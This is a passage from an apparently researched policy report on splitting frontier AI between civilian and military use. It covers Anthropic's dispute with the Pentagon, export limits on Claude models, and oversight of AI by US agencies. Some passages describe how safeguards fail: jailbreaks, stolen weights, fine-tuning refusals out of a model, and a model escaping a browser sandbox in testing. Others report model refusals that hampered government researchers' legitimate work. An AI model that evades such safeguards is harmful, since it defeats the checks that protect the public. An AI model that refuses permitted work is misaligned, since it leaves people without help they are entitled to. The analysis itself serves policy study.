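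The evidence that such refusals would matter in combat is thinner. According to Steptoe, the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This matches a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative site PJ Media, adds that the appeals record describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence, which are closer to military work. But the judges had to decide only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, not whether Claude would fail in an operation, and they resolved doubts about the law in the government's favor because national security was at stake.

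The disease researchers' problem shows how a design choice made for civilian users can affect government work. A developer that sells to the public has good reason to make a model cautious about dangerous germs. That caution hinders government scientists whose job is to study those germs, and their agency cannot remove it by changing a contract. Anthropic could make the model more useful to the agency, as it did for national security agencies with a version called Claude Gov, but the agency would still depend on Anthropic to know which refusals to remove.

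If ordinary training counts as manipulation, the ruling also applies well beyond Anthropic. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and Mondaq warns contractors that safety guardrails and limits on use can now qualify as a supply-chain risk if they might disrupt a government function. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" in its contract could still deliver a model that refuses one of them. The majority's reasoning would let the department exclude that company too, although officials would probably ask for a fix first if they trusted the company.

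### After the ruling

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had transformed a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). It also objected to the lack of notice and to the dismissal of its evidence of retaliation. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

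The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a prediction, and the court could rehear the case and still reach the same result.

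The FASCSA designation is meant to separate Claude's military uses from its other uses by contract. A defense contractor may not use Claude to perform a covered contract, but it may generally keep using the model for unrelated commercial or office work. The contractor must make a reasonable inquiry before promising the government that no covered work relies on Claude, and it should be able to document the separation. This arrangement is more practical than Hegseth's original ban on all business with Anthropic, which the government's lawyers admitted had no basis in law.

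The line between defense contract work and other work is still hard to apply. If a firm's programmer uses Claude to write a software library for a bank and the firm later puts that library into a military system, the firm has to decide whether it has used Claude to perform the defense contract. Steptoe also notes that the department had not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly. The department had suggested that Claude could not run on certain systems even for work outside a defense contract, a restriction that may exceed the department's powers.

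### The June shutdown

On 12 June, while both lawsuits were pending, the Commerce Department required a license to give any foreign person access to two of Anthropic's newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company switched off both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

In export law a foreign person is anyone who is not an American citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a person with protected status, such as a refugee. Location does not matter, so the term includes a German engineer on a work visa in Ohio. An online service usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which proves citizenship. A company that sells through other firms knows even less, because a hospital or bank may give thousands of employees access through one account. Checking everyone's status would have taken far longer than a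 day, so switching the model off was the quickest way to be sure of obeying the order.

Whether remote access is an export is disputed. The department's regulations define an export mainly as sending an item out of the country, or releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Someone who uses Claude over the internet sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay in a data center. In 2009 the department advised that selling computing power over a network was not in itself an export, since the provider did not send customers any controlled item. The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2024 to extend export controls to remote access, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. Opponents of a broad reading can cite the bill as a sign that existing law did not cover remote access, though lawmakers sometimes write a bill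 to clarify a power an agency already has.

There is, however, a practical case for controlling access to models as well as their weights. A foreign hacker who wants a model to find software flaws doesn't need the weights, because he can get the same help through a subscription. A rule that covered only files would miss the way most people use these models. Some answers may also contain controlled technical information, and sending those abroad could be an export whether or not access is. But this last argument justifies controls on particular answers, and is a much weaker reason to license every use of a model, including help with a school essay.

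In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, and the Trump administration said that May that it would rescind it. The rule would have let a company keep selling the public access to its models as long as the weights stayed on approved computers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead controlled access, which was the product ordinary customers were buying.

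Service resumed after 18 days, too soon for a court to decide fully whether remote access is an export. In California, Anthropic waited 17 days for a preliminary injunction, which is only a provisional ruling. A challenge would also have been harder to win than the one over the supply-chain designation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most licensing decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that let Lin set aside Hegseth's designation as arbitrary. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers.

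The government can much more easily keep nuclear export controls from affecting domestic users. If it refuses a license to ship enriched uranium abroad, American power stations keep running because their fuel is separate from the shipment. Fable 5's foreign and domestic customers used the same service, and the seller could not quickly tell them apart, so Americans lost access too. The order also sorted people by nationality instead of by what they were doing, so it treated a French dentist the same as a foreign intelligence officer.

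Some of the damage came from how quickly the restriction took effect, and preparation could reduce it. Banks already check customers' identities, and an AI company could build a similar system if it knew in advance which models would need one. It could then keep serving verified Americans during a restriction, though users would lose some privacy and people who cannot prove their status would be excluded. But an identity check separates users by citizenship, which does not separate a model's civilian uses from its military ones. The shutdown has since prompted proposals for new bodies to oversee AI.

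### The limits of two cases about one company

Anthropic is an unusual case because it set conditions in public and then refused to drop them. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The court records cannot show whether rival companies' models refuse fewer military requests, because nobody sued over those models. They also cannot show how often a refusal delays real military work. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with an operation, and its government customers had praised Claude's performance outside the contract talks.

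Politics also makes the supply-chain case hard to interpret. If Lin is right that the government acted out of retaliation, a less hostile administration might have ended the contract quietly, and the NRC and the Treasury could have kept using Claude. Claude would still have been trained to refuse, but nobody would have called its refusals a threat to national security. The majority on the Washington court saw no link between the designation and Anthropic's speech, so the two courts also disagree about retaliation.

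Both disputes also concerned closed models. The Commerce Department could restrict access to Fable 5 through one company, which it could not have done with an open-weight model. The two cases do not show how a government would fare with a developer that wanted to cooperate and had months to prepare separate versions for different customers.

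## Can the line be drawn by version, customer or use instead?

Developers and governments already divide frontier AI without classifying the underlying model as for civilian or weapons use. They release different versions, choose who may run the model and where, write rules about what it may do, or limit the weapons it could control. These methods all leave the same general abilities on both sides of the line, so much depends on who checks compliance and how hard the line is to cross.

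| Line drawn by | How it works | Who checks it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | The developer adds or removes safeguards, or trains a special edition | Mostly the developer, with some outside testers | Someone removes the safeguards, gets around them or steals the weights |
| Customer and place | Only approved organizations or closed networks get the model | The developer vets customers, and the government guards its own networks | One customer does both civilian and military work |
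| Use | A contract, policy or law rules out certain tasks | The developer's monitors, the military's own reviewers, or a regulator | Nobody outside can see the use, or the wording leaves room for it |
| Weapon | A treaty or policy limits the weapon, whatever software it runs | Inspectors and satellites | Military work that needs no weapon escapes the limit |

### Versions of one model

In June 2025 Anthropic announced separate models for American national security agencies. According to the company's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), they refuse less often when handling classified material and are better at intelligence documents, certain foreign languages and security data. Only people who work in classified environments can use them, and Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that they can run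 at the top-secret level. Anthropic gave no technical details, but post-training can produce all these kinds of improvement.

A year later Anthropic released what it describes as the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks or run important infrastructure. The two versions differ mainly in a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival one. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic can also lift the safeguards separately, and its planned program for biologists would offer Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the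 cyber ones.

OpenAI made a similar division with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level of its own safety framework, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would limit the most advanced security features to a small group of testers. More defenders would get them later through the Daybreak Blue program.

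The owner of a model can easily undo these differences. Anthropic can turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5 by no longer blocking certain requests, whereas turning reactor fuel into weapons uranium takes an enrichment plant. Downgrading uranium also changes it physically. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted about 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its warheads and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel, which would have to be enriched again for use in bombs. A developer that puts safeguards on a model, by contrast, still has the unrestricted model.

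For everyone else, how hard it is to get around a safeguard depends on where it is. Classifiers run outside the weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would in effect have Mythos 5. OpenAI strengthened the protection and encryption of its model weights during Astra's development with the danger of such theft in mind. Refusals that a developer trains into a model stay in the copied weights, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning.

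A customer who can reach the model only through the company's service has a harder job, because he needs a jailbreak, a way of wording or arranging requests that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that would work on almost any request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one during a brief early test. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve.

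The developer does most of this checking itself, and it has business reasons to loosen its safeguards. Anthropic sends most biology and chemistry questions put to Fable 5, including harmless ones, to the weaker model, and expects some customers to find its safeguards frustrating. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to admit more customers to the full version.

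Versions of this kind separate people a company trusts with dangerous skills from everyone else, rather than civilian work from military work. An electricity company and an army's cyber unit would both want Mythos 5. A developer also can't easily build a civilian version that lacks dangerous skills. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions are a step in designing gene therapies, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The models did better than specialized protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task.

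### Approved customers and closed networks

A developer can also keep the model unchanged and limit which customers get it. Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to members of Project Glasswing, its program for securing critical software. It planned to add members in consultation with the US government, and has announced an extension to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. But eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported in September that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was open only to certain American organizations. OpenAI also chooses among governments. It wrote in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that within a month it had set up cyber defense partnerships with eight countries, including Japan, Germany and Poland, and with European Union bodies.

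Placing the model on a closed network adds a barrier that the government enforces with the guards, clearances and network rules it already uses to protect other secrets. Claude, for example, runs on classified networks inside software from Palantir, a defense contractor, and only people with clearances can reach it there.

Neither vetting nor a closed network controls what an approved customer does with the model. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that more than 10,000 staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would get access to the company's AI for research on nuclear deterrence, energy security and materials science. Livermore is one of the weapons laboratories that ERDA took over from the AEC. A rule based on customers would have to classify the whole laboratory as military, including its energy research, or as civilian, including its weapons scientists.

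Isolation also stops the developer from supervising how the model is used. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect misuse spread over many requests. It cannot do this for a copy of Claude on a military network, where it cannot see what users type.

OpenAI chose the opposite arrangement for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates its own classifiers, and cleared OpenAI engineers help the department use it. The department agreed to this on 27 February, days before Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. By its own account, OpenAI kept more ongoing control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude.

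### GPS and its two levels of service

The United States has offered two levels of service from one system before, with the Global Positioning System (GPS). GPS satellites broadcast their position and the exact time, and a receiver works out its distance from each satellite by how long the signal took to arrive. The signal travels about 30 centimeters in a billionth of a second, so a clock error of 100 billionths of a second makes the distance wrong by about 30 meters.

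In the 1990s the Defense Department deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal, a practice called Selective Availability. Military receivers had secret keys that let them remove the errors. A civilian receiver was accurate to about 100 meters, and a military one to roughly 20.

This line did not hold, even though the government owned every satellite and controlled the keys, because the military itself needed the civilian version. During the Gulf War of 1990–91 it did not have enough military receivers, so troops used civilian ones, and the department switched the errors off for months.

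Civilians also learned to cancel the errors. A station at a precisely surveyed spot can compare its true position with its GPS position and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers, which have almost the same error. The US Coast Guard ran such stations for ships, so one part of the government was paying to remove errors that another part was adding.

President Clinton ended the practice on 1 May 2000. Businesses, drivers and emergency services would benefit from a better signal, and the military had shown that it could deny GPS to an enemy in a particular region without degrading it for the whole world. The department kept its encrypted signals, which are harder to fake, so two levels of service remained, but the government no longer deliberately degraded the civilian one.

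Restricted AI models are under similar pressure, because open-weight models give attackers a way around the restriction, as the correction stations did for GPS users. Withholding the skill makes sense while few others can supply it, but it puts defenders at a greater disadvantage as the substitutes improve. Claude Gov is more like the encrypted signal, because hardly any civilians need a model that works well with classified documents. The AI line is weaker in that someone who copies a model's weights has the whole model, whereas nobody could copy the satellites by buying or stealing a receiver.

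### Rules about use

A limit on use applies to what people do with a model, whichever version they have. Two such limits on Claude led to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own agreement with three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions.

The contract language OpenAI published is less absolute. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause does not apply where no rule requires human control.

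The main policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023, sets rules for autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review some of these weapons before development and again before use. These rules apply whichever model a weapon uses, so nobody has to decide whether the model is civilian. But the department reviews its own weapons, can waive the senior review in an urgent case, and can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

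OpenAI answers that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published language gives the directive's date, but the clause on human control refers to law and policy in general. The company also argues that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because the weapon would need its own copy. That argument is good for a drone that has lost its radio link, but weaker for one that stays connected or for a model in a data center that chooses targets for other machines to attack.

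Three days after the agreement, the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. The ban covers "deliberate" tracking, so a dispute over an analyst's search could depend on what the analyst meant to find.

The principles OpenAI published in July 2026 for all its national security work do not rule out using its models for targeting. Humans need not approve every action, but they must make informed decisions about the type of target, how long the system may operate and over what area. A commander who sent drones to destroy radar sites in a marked area over the next two hours might meet this standard without approving individual strikes. Systems that automate much of the targeting process get closer review. The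 company also rejects a fixed line between offense and defense, since the same operation can count as either depending on its purpose.

OpenAI considers the contract's restrictions consistent with these principles. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still reported in late November that the company bars the military from using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". That summary is stricter than the principles, under which OpenAI objects to such systems only when they lack appropriate human authorization and limits set by people. Much therefore depends on how OpenAI interprets "appropriate" in each case. It expects to build precedents as a court does, but has only promised to share them internally.

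OpenAI can watch for violations through its classifiers and cleared staff, and can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. The department could then move to another supplier, as it did after its break with Anthropic. OpenAI argues that elected governments should settle the most important of these questions, and supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The European Union's AI Act already draws a line based on use. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private company. According to *Recital 24* of the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the exclusion applies only "if, and insofar as" a system is marketed or used for those purposes.

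The Act can therefore cover a system when one customer uses it but not when another does. If an army adopts a commercial chatbot, the Act does not cover the army's military use, but the company still has to comply for its other customers. If a developer sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act covers the system, although the army's own use is still excluded. Anyone who uses a military system for civilian work, even temporarily, such as routing relief supplies after a flood, has to make sure it complies.

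This approach lets the EU regulate general models without deciding whether they are civilian. But the Act does not limit military uses, and the boundary is unclear. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which covers ordinary policing. Police who use face recognition to find a suspect have to follow the Act, but an intelligence service that uses the same software to find the same person may not have to. A government that dislikes the Act's requirements has an incentive to call its work national security.

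### Limits on weapons

Hickey prefers to limit weapons platforms, the missiles, aircraft and other machines that carry out an attack, and leave general models alone. Countries could then keep the models' economic benefits while restraining the most dangerous military uses. The GPS rules included a limit of this kind. For years, American export law treated a receiver as a munition if it was designed to work above about 18 kilometers and 1,000 knots, an altitude and speed reached by missiles but not cars.

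Hickey's main example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Both governments thought these missiles made war more likely and were confident they could recognize the other side's. Inspectors counted missiles, examined serial numbers and watched crews destroy them. The ban covered missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones, so inspectors did not have to work out what kind of warhead a missile was meant to carry.

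The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which it allowed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* how experts developed equipment to distinguish them by the neutrons their warheads gave off. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so the readings differed. Trained people on both sides could check the readings against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US Energy Department laboratory, find no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what a model's internal calculations mean, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

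A treaty on AI weapons would therefore have to limit things an inspector can see or measure, such as range, payload and the number of weapons. It could hardly limit autonomy. Hickey notes that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was using, because its owner can easily change the software. A drone that needed a human pilot during an inspection could choose its own targets after an update the next day. Drones are among the weapons most likely to use AI, and even their hardware is hard to classify as civilian or military.

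Physical limits can fail too. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a cruise missile that could fly more than 500 kilometers. Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometers. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

Limits on weapons also miss military work that needs no weapon, such as analyzing intelligence, planning a campaign or breaking into a power company's computers, where inspectors would have no missiles to count. For software, Hickey suggests that governments test one another's models, beginning with allies, under an arrangement based on the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Testing a model that anyone can buy would reveal few secrets, but testing a military version could reveal, for example,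 that it can track mobile nuclear launchers, which its owner would have good reason to hide from a rival.

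## Who in the US government judges, buys and promotes frontier AI?

Critics distrusted the AEC because it promoted nuclear power and also judged its safety. No US agency builds frontier models, so that exact conflict cannot recur. But an agency that judges a model may also want to use it. In 2026 the Trump administration gave the main job of judging models' hacking abilities to the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks and already uses one of the models.

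| Body | What it judges | What it buys or uses | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Which models have dangerous cyber skills | Frontier models, to defend and probe networks | AI in national security systems |
| Defense Department, the NSA's parent | The models it installs | AI from eight companies, under agreements of May 2026 | Fast adoption by the armed forces |
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Models it can get access to | Nothing beyond its tests | American AI, through its parent department |
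| Super Intelligence Force | AI's risks, in a report to the president | Nothing itself, but some members run agencies that buy | American leadership in AI |

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Most of it concerns defending government and private computers, but Section 3 deals with new AI models.

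First, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process". Its secret tests measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The agencies had to consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses CAISI.

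Second, the NSA director sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". He consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Defense Department officials. The Commerce Department is not on this second list. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model, but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) says he rules on each model. A company that disagrees cannot appeal under the order, which creates no right enforceable in court.

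Like a compute threshold, this one will become outdated as models improve. If it stays fixed, it will soon cover ordinary commercial models. Raising it would exempt models that the NSA had called dangerous a year earlier. Outsiders cannot tell which the agency has chosen.

Third, a developer may ask the government whether a model is covered and give it access for up to 30 days. It may also help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model next. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to those partners, although press accounts often describe them as 30 days before public release. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), an earlier draft proposed 90 days. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.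 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

Fourth, the order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Companies can decline the program but not the designation, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology non-profit, has pointed out. The order attaches no duties to the designation, so for now it mainly affects a company's reputation and its dealings with the government.

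The ban on licensing applies only to that section. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models. A company deciding whether to volunteer now knows the government also has a compulsory tool. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that lawmakers consider how the episode affects companies' willingness to cooperate. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials worked with Anthropic on security before its models returned, and with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

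A White House official claimed that the government had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials in Washington to review what Forlini calls the current draft. The White House did not plan to publish it. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in an open letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), that Congress needed the text to write its own rules.

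The White House told developers in August that the testing program would leave out open-weight models, according to Defense One. Early testing is most valuable for these models, because a developer can't withdraw weights that people have downloaded. Leaving them out may matter less than it seems, since some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer for testing.

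### CAISI loses its public voice

Until June, CAISI was the government's main tester of commercial models. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let it test their major models before and after release. In late 2024 it published results from tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it had run with its British counterpart. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give it early access to their models too, as PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reported.

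CAISI also tested Chinese models, which it could download without an agreement. In September 2025 it reported that a DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested.

The June order did not mention CAISI. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to reverse this (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it and CAISI to work together. He also valued CAISI's published tests because they helped businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". Safety tests that steer customers toward American products also promote those products, so the civilian tester had a conflict of interest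 too, though a milder one than the NSA's.

The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that by November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Officials hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear officials there could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the center more money.

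NIST still measures AI models. In July it launched a platform that grades them in selected areas using its own data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). CAISI was never fully open, since its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require public results, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June it also lost the freedom to publish when it chose to.

Britain and the European Union put their testers in civilian bodies, but neither fully separates judging AI from promoting it. The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's $10 million budget and still publishes its results. It cannot compel companies to cooperate, and it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to bring their models into public services. The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers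 that the American and British testers lack. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a general-purpose model and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office is also charged with promoting European AI, and the Act does not cover military use, so the Office has no authority over the work that most interests the NSA.

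### The task force and the accord

The Super Intelligence Force is led by the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, and has three vice chairs, who run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research and engineering, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Emil Michael, the vice chair from the Pentagon, wrote the memo justifying one of its two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon is the government's most demanding AI customer, and Michael represents it on a panel that will advise on how to oversee its suppliers.

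The White House has released little about the task force, so public knowledge of its charter comes from press reports. The task force must consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. It must also assess the potential effects of too much regulation. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that industry would remain mainly responsible for managing risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The administration may extend the task force or hand its functions to a government agency.

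Its report to Trump is due within 120 days, which means by 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement on 4 October, or about two weeks later if it began with the first meeting in mid-October. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the group adopted its charter at that meeting and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of models. Sacks, a leading opponent of the 90-day review, co-chairs the council and so will help write the government's account of the risks.

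Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." This is a serious argument, since a rival with stronger AI could attack American networks. But the AEC's promoters might have said the same about reactors, and nobody on the task force has the sole job of arguing the other side. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael turns model safety into a national security matter, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

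The companies had already agreed to police themselves. The accord that Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September is a single page that commits each of them to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative site, quotes its text:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into systems unintentionally.
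2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The design resembles financial auditing, which Clayton knows well as a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But auditors of listed American companies work to common standards, and Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect them. The accord has no government-appointed auditor and no set method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies plan to meet regularly to write the standards themselves, and they can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them.

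Clayton announced in mid-October that the task force had a "protocol and path" for making sure the companies carried out the accord. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration still had not explained how it would monitor them. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### A bill that would make the customer the inspector

In October Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed using Pentagon contracts to impose obligations on suppliers. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to AI contractors with defense deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the rules.

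Contractors would have to disclose who can access their model weights, how they protect the weights, and when their models had evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would report national security incidents, such as theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and flaws or worrying behavior within seven days of judging them significant.

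These would be binding duties, which neither the June order nor the accord imposes, and they would cover more than cyber skills. The drawback is that the Pentagon would receive the reports as a customer. It has good reason to care whether a model is secure and obedient, but less reason to care how it treats a bank's customers or helps a stranger with a virus. The duties would not apply to a developer that sold nothing to the military. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

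### Should the NSA be the judge?

The NSA is well qualified to test frontier AI. Its staff find and exploit software flaws for a living, so they can tell whether a model's attack would work against a real target. They know from intelligence which weaknesses foreign hackers look for. They also have classified networks for tests that would be dangerous to publish. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. CAISI, with $10 million a year and no permanent director, could not easily replace this expertise.

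The difficulty is that the NSA wants to use the skill it is measuring. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. Defense One, citing the New York Times, also reported that the agency was already trying out Anthropic's Mythos on American military networks and testing whether it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum that told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The stated purpose of the NSA's AI security center, now the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, is to promote the "secure development, integration, and adoption" of AI in national security systems.

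This conflict could lead the agency to play down a model's dangers so that the developer keeps selling to it, or to exaggerate them so that few others get the same tool. No public evidence suggests that it has done either, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the tests and the threshold are secret. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Drug and car regulators, by contrast, publish their criteria, and courts and journalists can examine their records.

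When the NSA tests a good model during early access, the model may find unknown flaws in widely used software. The agency could report them to the software's makers or keep them for spying. The order sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate repairs, but Section 3 does not require testers to send it what they find. That section makes access subject to "appropriate" limits on use, but whether those limits cover newly found flaws depends on the unpublished framework.

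The NSA has kept such flaws before. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. After a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released the NSA's tool for exploiting it that April, other hackers built the tool into the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, but many computers did not have it. That case weakens the argument that the NSA is the safest place for dangerous capabilities. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about AI models in federal systems could attract attackers.

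### What happened when the NSA helped write encryption standards

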